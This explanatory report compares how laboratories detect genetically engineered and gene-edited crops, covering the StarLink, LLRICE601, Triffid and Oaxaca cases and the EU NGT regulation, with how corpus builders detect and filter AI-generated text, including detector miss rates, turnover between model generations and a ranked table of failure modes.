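When the share p is small, the number of seeds needed is about 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many seeds. The size of the lot hardly matters, and a sample of 3,000 seeds works as well for a shipload as for a truckload if both are well mixed.

Finding one engineered seed in a sample does not establish that the lot exceeds a limit. A lot with 0.5% engineered seed is legal without a label if the event is approved and the presence is accidental. Yet a sample of 330 seeds from that lot would contain at least one engineered seed about 81% of the time. Measuring a true share of 0.9% to within about 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 seeds.

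Laboratories can handle such numbers because they grind many seeds together and test the flour. The size of each batch is limited because one engineered seed must still contribute enough DNA for the test to detect. Poor mixing is harder to deal with. If all the engineered grain came from one farm and sits in one corner of a ship's hold, a scoop from the opposite corner will contain none, however large the scoop. Inspectors therefore combine many small scoops from different parts of a cargo.

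### Isolation distances and certified seed

Seed producers tried to keep varieties pure long before genetic engineering. A breeder maintains a small stock of each variety, and growers multiply it over several generations into the certified seed that farmers buy. In North America these generations are called breeder, foundation, registered and certified seed. Inspectors check what was previously grown in the field and examine the growing crop for plants that do not match the variety. The label on the bag lets a buyer trace the seed lot back through the system.

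Growers also keep seed crops away from other fields of the same species. EU rules require 200 metres for certified maize seed. For maize not grown for seed, Germany requires 150 metres between engineered and conventional fields and 300 metres between engineered and organic fields. These distances greatly reduce cross-pollination but do not eliminate it, and they do not stop a combine from carrying leftover seed from one field into the next harvest.

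Seed certification allows more impurity than the rules on unapproved events. First-generation certified wheat in the EU must be 99.7% pure, so up to three plants in 1,000 may belong to another variety. That hardly affects a farmer's harvest, but a 0.3% share of an unapproved event would make the grain illegal as food. Inspectors judge purity mostly by eye, and a plant engineered to tolerate a herbicide looks like its neighbours until someone sprays them with the herbicide.

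The system's main strength is that farmers start again from a controlled stock each time they buy certified seed, whereas saved seed carries over whatever has mixed into it. But if the foundation seed contains an unapproved event, every certified lot grown from it can contain that event too.

### StarLink, LLRICE601 and Triffid

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize from Aventis, for animal feed and industrial use only. Its insecticidal protein, Cry9C, broke down slowly in digestion tests, so the agency could not rule out that it might cause allergies. Growers had to keep StarLink, and any maize grown within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of it, out of the food supply.

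In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. StarLink grew on only about 0.4% of US maize land that year, but grain elevators combine the harvests of many farms. Companies recalled about 300 food products, and Aventis gave up StarLink's registration. US health officials investigated 28 people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink's Cry9C protein had caused them.

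Exporters then tested maize in samples of 2,400 kernels, which gives about a 99% chance of detecting contamination if 0.2% of the kernels carry it. Carter and Smith estimated in 2007 that the contamination had lowered US maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year. By 2008 so little Cry9C remained that the EPA advised millers to stop testing for it. It probably helped that farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year, so few of them replanted contaminated grain.

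The herbicide-tolerant rice LLRICE601 never went on sale. Aventis ended field trials of it in 2001, the year before Bayer bought Aventis's crop business. In August 2006 the US Department of Agriculture announced that Bayer had found traces of LLRICE601 in commercial long-grain rice, at about six grains in 10,000. At that level, an inspector would have to sample about 5,000 grains to have a 95% chance of catching it. No test for LLRICE601 was registered, so laboratories had to wait for Bayer to supply one.

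Investigators traced one source of the engineered rice LLRICE601 to foundation seed of Cheniere, a conventional variety. The two had grown at the same research station in Louisiana, but after 14 months the U.S. Department of Agriculture could not tell whether pollen or a seed mix-up was responsible. The department approved LLRICE601 three months after announcing the contamination, but the rice remained illegal in Europe, so the approval did not help exporters who sold there. In 2011, Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

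Triffid, a flax variety from the University of Saskatchewan, had full approval in Canada, but flax growers feared losing their European customers and persuaded the authorities to deregister it in 2001. Companies crushed the existing seed stocks. In 2009 German inspectors found Triffid in food, and over the following months it turned up in more than 30 countries. Canada had sent most of its flax exports to the EU, and that trade largely stopped until exporters agreed on a testing programme.

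Testing soon found Triffid in the breeder seed of two other varieties, which partly explains how it survived. Many Canadian farmers also plant saved flax seed, so Triffid could persist on farms after shops stopped selling it. The university eventually rebuilt its main varieties from seed that had tested clean. Recalling only certified seed would have left the contaminated breeder seed and farmers' saved seed in place.

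None of the three cases was shown to have harmed anyone's health. The costs arose because regulators required purer seed and grain than commercial handling could deliver.

### The dispute over maize in Oaxaca

Mexico stopped allowing farmers to plant engineered maize in 1998 because the crop originated there and farmers still grow thousands of local varieties. In 2001 Quist and Chapela reported in *Nature* that engineered DNA had entered some of these local varieties in the mountains of Oaxaca, a southern state. Two later studies looked for the engineered DNA in the same region.

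| Study | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quist and Chapela (2001) | Six landrace cobs collected in 2000 | 35S promoter in four cobs |
| Ortiz-García and colleagues (2005) | 153,746 seeds from 870 plants in 125 fields, collected in 2003 and 2004 | No engineered DNA |
| Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues (2009) | Seeds from 23 localities in 2001, nine in 2002 and two in 2004 | Engineered DNA in three localities in 2001, none in 2002 and both in 2004 |

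Quist and Chapela used ordinary PCR to look for the 35S promoter in maize and got weak but visible signals, which they took as evidence of engineered DNA. They then used inverse PCR to read the unknown DNA on either side of a known piece, and concluded that the inserts had scattered to many places in the maize genome. Critics did most damage to this second claim. Two groups argued that the primers had stuck to the maize's own DNA and produced meaningless sequences. Quist and Chapela conceded that they had misidentified some of the sequences but defended the finding that engineered DNA was present. In 2002 *Nature* stated that the evidence had not been sufficient to justify publishing the paper, though it did not retract it.

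The weak signals could also have come from laboratory contamination, since PCR can copy a trace of DNA from another sample. Even without contamination, six cobs were too few to show how common the engineered DNA was.

Ortiz-García and colleagues had a far larger sample. Two commercial laboratories tested it for two genetic elements, at least one of which was present in every commercial GM maize. If the 153,746 seeds were independent draws, finding neither element would mean with 95% confidence that the true share of seeds with inserted genes was below about 0.002%. But seeds from one cob share a mother plant, and if that plant lacks the inserted gene, its seeds can carry the gene only if pollen brought it in. Counting the 870 mother plants instead gives an upper limit of about 0.34%. The right figure for the landraces lies between the two. Cleveland and colleagues made a similar criticism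 in 2005.

The gene's distribution matters even more. Farmers in Oaxaca save seed and exchange it with relatives and neighbours, so an engineered kernel planted in one village may leave many descendants there and none in the next valley. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues found engineered DNA in three of 23 localities. A random survey of nine of those localities would miss all three about one time in five, no matter how many seeds the team tested. This alone could explain why their 2002 samples were negative. In 2004 they returned to two localities that had tested positive before. That is a good way to check whether the DNA is still there, but it cannot provide an average for the region.

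A company that tests grain cargoes may dismiss a faint signal because a false alarm can stop a shipment, while an ecologist looking for a rare gene has more reason to pursue it. Schoel and Fagan, from a commercial laboratory used in the 2005 study, argued that the positive results in the 2009 study were too weak to count as a discovery. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues responded that commercial methods could miss real positives in landraces.

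Engineered maize most likely reached some Oaxacan fields but was rare and patchy. It probably arrived because farmers planted imported grain sold as food. It is less clear whether it stayed. The 2004 positives fit either a gene that had persisted since 2001 or a new introduction, and Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues did not choose between these explanations.

### Plants without foreign DNA

In all these cases, laboratories looked for foreign DNA. A gene-edited plant may contain none. Tools such as CRISPR cut the genome at a chosen place, and the plant's repair system then deletes, adds or changes a few DNA letters. Breeders can remove the editing tool's DNA through later crosses, leaving only the altered sequence.

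The European Network of GMO Laboratories distinguishes detecting such a change in DNA from identifying its origin. A laboratory can often detect the change if it knows the sequence. One edited maize is missing a stretch of several thousand DNA letters, and a PCR test with primers on either side of the gap can find the deletion. Changes of one or a few letters are harder to detect because the test must copy the altered sequence but not the nearly identical original. Specially modified primers can do this.

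A test can detect a DNA change perfectly without identifying where the change came from. Thale cress, a standard laboratory plant, gains roughly seven new mutations per billion DNA letters in each generation. If maize mutates at a similar rate, any particular one-letter change will arise naturally in more than 10,000 of the roughly three trillion plants in one US harvest. A laboratory that finds the change can't tell whether it came from gene editing, a natural mutation or older breeding methods that use radiation or chemicals. Searching DNA databases doesn't settle the question, because nobody has sequenced every plant. The network warns that a test for a non-unique sequence might not stand up in court.

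Finding unknown edits is harder still. The usual screen does not work because edited plants have no shared promoter to look for. Whole-genome sequencing finds many differences between any two plants but does not show which ones someone made on purpose. It also works poorly on foods with several ingredients and generally does not measure how much edited material they contain. A plant with several edits may pass on only some of them, so laboratories would need a test for each edit.

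### The EU's new rules

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GMO law. That law required a test that could identify each product, and for some edited plants no such test was possible. The EU adopted a replacement, Regulation 2026/1388, in June 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), which the European Parliament approved, contains the regulation's full text.

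The regulation covers plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) that use only DNA available to conventional breeders. It divides them into two categories, with category 1 for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In edited plants in this category, each substitution or insertion may be at most 20 DNA letters long, but a deletion may be any length. No protein-coding sequence may have more than three such changes. A plant may have up to 20 modifications per set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, could have up to 120. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change.

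| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Test and samples from the developer | Not required | Required, with adjustments if identification is not feasible |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and identification number | GMO label |
| Label on food | None | GMO label |
| Organic farming | Banned, but accidental presence is not a breach | Banned |

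A developer seeking category 1 status submits studies, DNA sequence data and a description of the technique. An authority then has 30 working days to assess whether the plant qualifies. A public database will list the plant, its traits and the technique, but the developer may ask to keep the DNA sequence confidential. If the request succeeds, an outside laboratory may not know what to test for.

Category 1 doesn't match what laboratories can detect. The maize with several thousand missing letters would meet the category's size rule, but a laboratory can readily detect the gap. An exact 20-letter insertion is also unlikely to occur twice by chance, because about a trillion sequences of that length are possible. Parliament had proposed that developers supply a way to detect and identify these plants, but Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GM crops, reports that negotiators dropped the requirement.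 So in addition to the category 1 plants whose origin no test can prove, some will be untraceable by testing only because no one has to provide the test.

Critics object to both the missing tests and the missing labels. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), the consumer group SAFE objects to a category of "invisible and undetectable" plants. The ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GMO-free food industry, argues that the rules make it much harder for companies to avoid these plants. Supporters can reply that a food label inspectors cannot check would reward dishonest sellers. That argument is strong for one-letter edits but weak for large deletions.

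According to the European Commission, the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO law until then. The Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed rules for early 2028 and plans guidance on what developers of category 2 plants should supply when no test can identify their product.

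Courts could still change the law. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia and a group of organic breeders have brought separate cases. Neither case suspends the regulation unless a court orders it.

England has its own law on "precision-bred" plants, which does not require food labels or traceability. A judge ruled in 2026 that ministers had made the regulations under this law unlawfully, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*. Case (2026) reported in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* that the High Court would consider the remedy in November.

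### When no test can settle origin

When a laboratory cannot prove a plant's origin, regulators have to rely on records. From 2028, NGT-1 seed sold to European farmers will carry a label and the plant's identification number, and official variety catalogues will include the same information. Seed bred from an NGT-1 plant by ordinary crossing will also have to list the identification number of its edited ancestor.

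Only the seed bag has to carry a label, so a miller who wants to avoid NGT-1 wheat must ask farmers which seed they planted and keep their grain separate. An auditor can compare the amount of seed a farmer bought with the harvest. If a farm bought enough conventional seed for 50 hectares but sold the wheat from 80 hectares as NGT-free, the extra grain needs an explanation, such as saved seed or fraud.

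Laboratory tests can still help check those records. Varieties differ genetically in many ways besides any edit, so a laboratory can compare a pure seed lot with a sample of the variety named on its label. A mismatch means the paperwork or the seed is wrong. This works much less well with flour from several varieties, or with plants that breeders have crossed repeatedly since the edit.

The organic rules allow for these limits. Farmers may not knowingly use category 1 plants, but an accidental trace does not put their crop in breach of the rules. Regulators can check whether a farmer bought suitable seed and took the usual precautions to keep crops apart, which is easier than proving where a one-letter change came from.

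Imports are the weakest point, because many countries do not regulate or label edited plants that contain no foreign DNA. The European Network of GMO Laboratories expects some of these plants to enter the EU unnoticed and concludes that enforcement will need more than laboratory testing. Buyers can require overseas suppliers to document their seed, but even complete documents will not reveal an edit that the breeder never recorded.

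## Whether detection can keep pace, and how exclusion is likely to fail

The web contains more synthetic text each year, so a detector that misses a constant share of it lets more through each year. The miss rate has to keep falling to hold residual contamination steady. How much this matters depends on what a corpus builder gains by telling human and synthetic text apart.

### What good labels are worth

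In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) calculated this gain for a very simple learner, which estimates how often people write about each subject on a fixed list. In each round the learner receives n documents, a share α written by people and the rest generated from its own previous estimate. It knows α and its previous estimate, but not which documents people wrote.

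Suppose the previous estimate for frozen pipes was 1%, the human share of new documents, α, is 0.1, and 1.1% of the new documents are about frozen pipes. The synthetic documents account for 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9 percentage points. The other 0.2 points come from the human tenth, so 2% of human documents are about frozen pipes. But dividing by 0.1 multiplies any sampling error by ten, and offsetting that takes a hundred times as many documents. A mixed batch of n documents therefore provides only about as much information as nα² human documents. With perfect labels, the learner could discard the synthetic documents and keep the nα human ones.

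A detector can raise nα² by a factor of at most

1 / (α + ε − αε)

Here ε compares two chances, that synthetic text produces a given detector reading and that human text produces it. It is the smallest ratio of the first to the second across all readings. For a yes-or-no detector, ε is close to the miss rate. If synthetic text passes as human 20% of the time and human text nearly always does, ε is about 0.2. For a million documents, this gives:

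| Human share α | No labels | Detector with ε = 0.2 | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 422,500 | At most about 587,000 | 650,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | At most about 36,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | At most about 480 | 10,000 |

When only 1% of the documents are human, the detector gives less than a twentieth of the benefit of perfect labels. Its factor cannot exceed 1/ε, or 5, however rare human text becomes. The learner would need an ε of about 0.01 to get half the benefit of perfect labels. A detector therefore stays useful only if its miss rate shrinks along with the human share. Perfect labels add much less at today's levels. With 35% contamination, the unlabelled batch is already worth about two-thirds as much as a perfectly labelled one.

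These figures are orders of magnitude, because the theory ignores constant factors. The theory also favours detection by assuming that the learner knows the human share, the detector's error rates and the exact source of every synthetic document, whereas synthetic text on the web comes from thousands of models. Kanabar and Gastpar concede that synthetic text may not come from a single known source. They also assume that watermarks leave the text unchanged and that people's choice of subjects never shifts. In one respect the theory is too pessimistic, because it measures the worst-case squared error over a list of unrelated subjects, but a language model that learns about frozen pipes also learns something about burst boilers.

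Earlier batches keep their value in this theory. If the first batch were a million human-written documents from before ChatGPT, they would all still count in every later round, and the 480 would hardly matter.

Filtering out a model's own output may also discard valid evidence, as in a game that Racca and colleagues analysed, where a learner's own sentences can return as examples. The learner can ignore any example that matches an earlier output, much as a provider might filter a crawl against its log. Under the strongest guarantee, this works without extra examples as long as the learner restricts its output at first. Under weaker guarantees it can fail, because the adversary can hold back a valid sentence until the learner has produced it, and the learner will then ignore real evidence. If the learner releases a whole model in each round and the adversary can use anything that model could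 write, even some tasks with a finite number of candidate languages become impossible. That version resembles an open-weight model, for which nobody holds a complete log.

### How far the miss rate has to fall

Rearranging the formula for residual contamination gives the highest miss rate that still meets a target:

miss rate = (1 − f) × T / (1 − T) × (1 − c) / c

Here T is the target, c the contamination share before filtering and f the false positive rate. With f at 1%, the limits are:

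| Contamination share before filtering | Highest miss rate for a 5% residual | Highest miss rate for a 1% residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 35% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

At 10% contamination, a detector can miss nearly half of all synthetic text and still meet the 5% target. At 35% contamination it can miss only about 10% of the synthetic text, and at 70% only about 2%.

Visokay and colleagues found that the synthetic share was rising fastest among English pages, by 10.8 percentage points a year, compared with 4.8 for pages with no English. If that continued, the English share would rise from 32.8% in August 2026 to 70% in early 2030. To keep synthetic pages to 5% of the English pages left after filtering, a detector could miss at most 10.7% of synthetic pages in August 2026, 6.7% a year later and 4.4% the year after that, so the limit would fall by more than a third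 each year.

Growth in the synthetic share of the web will probably slow before then, as it approaches the share among new pages, which for articles has stayed near half since 2024. If half of a crawl were synthetic, detectors would need a miss rate of about 5%.

The detectors tested on the RAID benchmark fall short of this. Open Pangram and Binoculars missed 27 to 28% of its synthetic texts. At that rate, they can hold synthetic text to 5% of what remains after filtering only while contamination stays below about 15%. Pangram 4 missed about 13%, which raises the limit to about 29%. By these figures, none of the three can already meet the 5% target on English pages, though RAID's texts are mostly from 2023 and may be a poor guide to current ones.

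Better classifiers can close this gap only while human and synthetic text remain different enough. Missing 47% of synthetic text at a 1% false positive rate requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.52 between the two, while missing only 2.2% requires about 0.97. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that neither human nor synthetic text has a single fixed distribution. A general-purpose detector has to separate every kind of human writing from the output of every model and prompt, so a very high TV for one pair is little evidence about how separable other pairs are.

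### When a new model generation arrives

An average miss rate also doesn't show sudden failures. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured these using 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new one from them. They then trained small classifiers on different sets of versions, with cutoffs set for 1% false positives.

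A classifier trained on a model version's output typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. When trained only on the same company's earlier versions, it still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions tested, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Accuracy fell abruptly at these two changes of generation, which also brought the largest changes in vocabulary, rather than declining steadily over time.

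Detection has to cover old models as well as new ones, because a crawl can contain pages from every model generation since 2022. Replacing old classifiers with new ones is not enough, since classifiers trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno tried to cover all 23 versions. Running 23 classifiers and acting whenever any of them flagged a text caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting the cutoffs of the 23 classifiers jointly was a better compromise, though it still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

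The commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Rewritten abstracts are probably harder to detect than a plumber's web page generated from a one-line prompt, so these miss rates may not apply to the web. The sudden drops in detection are more likely to occur there too, since Wix's new AI tool caused a similar drop on real websites.

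Retraining a detector to catch a new model's text takes time. Pangram's catch rate on abstracts written by GPT-5.4 stayed low from the model's release on 5 March 2026 until version 3.3.2 of the detector came out in May. Pangram reported a catch rate of 99.5% for the same model during that period. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length or prompts may explain the gap between the two rates.

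Suppose one provider's models write half of all new synthetic text, and the provider introduces a new generation once a year. A detector catches 4% of the new generation's text until its vendor retrains it, and 95% of all other synthetic text. With a three-month lag, the detector misses an average of about 16% of synthetic text over the year. If 35% of the text is synthetic before filtering, about 8% of what remains afterward is synthetic. Cutting the lag to one month lowers the miss rate to about 9% and the remaining synthetic share to just under 5%. If 70% of the text were synthetic before filtering, the remaining share would be more than 10% even with no lag.

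A corpus builder has an advantage over a journal editor because the builder can delay using crawled pages. The builder can keep the raw pages, rerun the detector after the vendor has retrained it, and only then start a training run. The detector's lag then makes the training data somewhat less current but leaves no lasting contamination.

Builders can also get an early warning of these failures. Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies for all 253 pairs of versions and found that the more these frequencies differed between two versions, the worse detectors transferred between them (rank correlation −0.85). Anyone can make this comparison on the day a model comes out, using only a sample of its text.

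### What salmon and crops suggest about text

Norway's salmon markers became outdated in much the same way, mainly because farms began using two more breeding lines. In both cases, a new source is a better reason to retest than the passage of time. But Norwegian researchers had about 14 years between choosing their first markers and publishing replacements, while the three AI companies released 23 versions in just over three years.

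Baselines are harder to replace for text than for fish. Hagen and colleagues expect a few missed hybrids to do little harm to a baseline made from modern Icelandic fish. A text baseline made the same way from new web pages could be much worse. If 35% of the pages were synthetic and the detector missed a fifth of those, about 10% of the supposedly human baseline would be synthetic. The missed pages would be the synthetic ones that the old detector scored as most human, and a new detector trained on them as human text would accept more pages like them.

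Old text is not a lasting substitute, because writing changes. When Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on sentences from 2010, it recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but only 73.4% from 2020. They know of no solution except paying people to write verifiably human text. A large commercial detector such as Pangram may cope better for now, since its estimate for 2025 was close to the one from Ren and colleagues' more drift-resistant method.

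Crop laboratories have to build their own tests for unapproved events and often cannot get samples, as Purnhagen, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection, identification and quantification of NGTs in EU authorization procedures*. Samples are easier to get from open-weight models, because anyone can download one and generate as much text as a detector needs. A privately fine-tuned model that writes for a content farm, and that no detector company has seen, is a closer match to an unapproved event.

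Dilution hides the origin of a single item more than it hides a shift in the average. A salmon with one farmed great-grandparent looks wild, and a chatbot's article looks human after enough editing. In both cases, a large sample can reveal a small average shift that can't be seen in any one fish or article. But people can also copy chatbot text word for word, which doesn't dilute it. Such text is more like an engineered gene, which stays whole in every plant that inherits it.

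Some AI involvement leaves no trace in the wording, much as a small gene edit can look like a natural mutation. Purnhagen and colleagues assessed a proposal to recognise edited rice by the genetic fingerprint of the variety in which breeders made the edit. The fingerprint identifies the variety but does not show whether a particular plant was edited, and it disappears when breeders cross the edit into other varieties. Similarly, judging a page by its website can show that the site relies on a chatbot but not who wrote a given paragraph, and it fails when another site republishes the text. Corpus builders could stop trying to find pages on which a chatbot only corrected the grammar, just as EU lawmakers stopped requiring a test for the simplest edits.

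A tolerance threshold works only if a test can measure contamination at that level. *A duplex sequencing approach for high-sensitivity detection of genome-edited plants* notes that standard PCR can measure conventional engineered crops at the EU's limits of 0.9% and 0.1%. No text detector is nearly that sensitive. A corpus builder can subtract the expected number of false positives, but if the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the builder can't distinguish 0.9% contamination from none. A 5% limit would be much easier to check.

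The most useful lesson is that a weak test can still estimate an average, as Norway's old genetic markers did for the ancestry of a river's fish long before anyone could reliably classify a single one. Norway rejects individual fish mainly when selecting hatchery breeding stock, where there are few fish to test and one mistake can spread to many offspring. A corpus builder could likewise set a rough limit on the share of synthetic text in pre-training data and strictly check each document in fine-tuning and test sets. But even a rough estimate of that share depends on knowing what fraction of synthetic text the detector catches, which can fall sharply when a new model is released.

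### Where the comparison breaks

Removing synthetic text from a corpus is far easier than removing farmed genes from a salmon population. Crews cannot remove farmed ancestry from a river without killing fish, and regulators cannot restore the earlier population from old scales. A corpus builder can delete a page without affecting the website, restore it if the detector was wrong, or return to an intact crawl from 2021.

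Synthetic text is also less concentrated in particular places than farmed fish ancestry is. Farmed ancestry is more common in Irish rivers near fish farms, so location helps regulators decide where to look. Visokay and colleagues found that the two least-linked groups of domains accounted for 78.8% of the rise in synthetic text since December 2021. But those groups hold 70.5% of all pages, so avoiding them would exclude most pages and still leave synthetic text in the rest.

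Detection of AI-generated text also lacks an institution like those that support crop and salmon testing. The EU's reference laboratory validates tests for approved crops, and Norway's Institute of Marine Research keeps genetic profiles of farmed fish. No public body collects dated samples and their prompts from each new language model, along with newly written human text. Such a collection would cost fairly little for open-weight models and commercial chatbots. New samples would have to be added within days of each release, and providers' terms can be an obstacle. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's models because of the company's requirements for using the models' output.

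### Ranking the failures

Methods tend to fail together when they depend on the same thing. Watermarks, output logs and provider-signed records all need the provider's cooperation, so text from someone's own copy of an open-weight model can escape all three. Detectors all depend on wording. On RAID, about 13% of synthetic texts got past both Open Pangram and Binoculars, but under 8% would have if the two detectors' misses had been unrelated. Misses overlap more when two detectors come from the same company. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of the texts that Open Pangram caught. Dated archives are the best fallback for older text because they need neither a provider nor a detector.

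No study has compared the likely failures side by side, so their order is a matter of judgement. In this table, the most pressing come first:

| Failure | Likelihood | Consequence | What fails together | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers do not filter by authorship | Already common, judging by published recipes | The corpus keeps roughly the web's synthetic share, or more | Every method, because nobody applies it | Detector scores for released corpora, by year |
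| A new model generation gets past detectors | Almost certain to recur | Most of that model's text stays until someone retrains | Older detectors and any estimate of what they missed | Tests on fresh output from every new model |
| Human baselines go out of date | Likely, but gradual | False positives rise and estimates drift | Cutoffs, corrections and the training of new detectors | New writing by people whose edits are logged |
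| Filters delete unusual human text | Likely | Rare subjects and smaller languages shrink | Detectors and ordinary quality filters | Separate false positive rates by language, subject and type of site |
| Synthetic text carries no provider's mark | Certain for much of the web | Moderate while detectors still work | Watermarks, logs and signed records | Providers' scans, compared with detector results |
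| Human and synthetic writing become indistinguishable | Unlikely soon | Permanent for methods that rely on wording | All detectors, old and new | A detector trained on current, matched text also fails |

Missing filters come first because the other weaknesses don't matter if developers don't filter at all. The lack of filtering probably has a modest effect on models at present, and developers could start filtering at any time.

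When detectors fail on new models, the result is more misleading because it can look like success. Suppose contamination rises from 30% to 35% while a detector's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of human text, the flagged share drops from about 28% to 22%, and a builder who watches only that figure would conclude that synthetic text was declining.

Outdated baselines rank above missing marks because they are harder to repair. A detector can still find an unmarked page, but a builder without recent human text cannot tell whether a rise in flags comes from chatbots or from changes in how people write. Builders can more easily measure how much unusual human text a filter deletes, at least on old pages. These deletions still matter a great deal because they can remove the variety the filter was supposed to protect.

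Convergence between human and AI writing comes last only because it seems distant. Detectors trained on matching text still work almost perfectly on abstracts, but Ren and colleagues leave open whether that will last, since models may learn to write more naturally while people pick up habits from chatbots. If the two become too similar to tell apart, retraining detectors will no longer help, and corpus builders will have to rely on watermarks, records made at the time of writing, and old archives.
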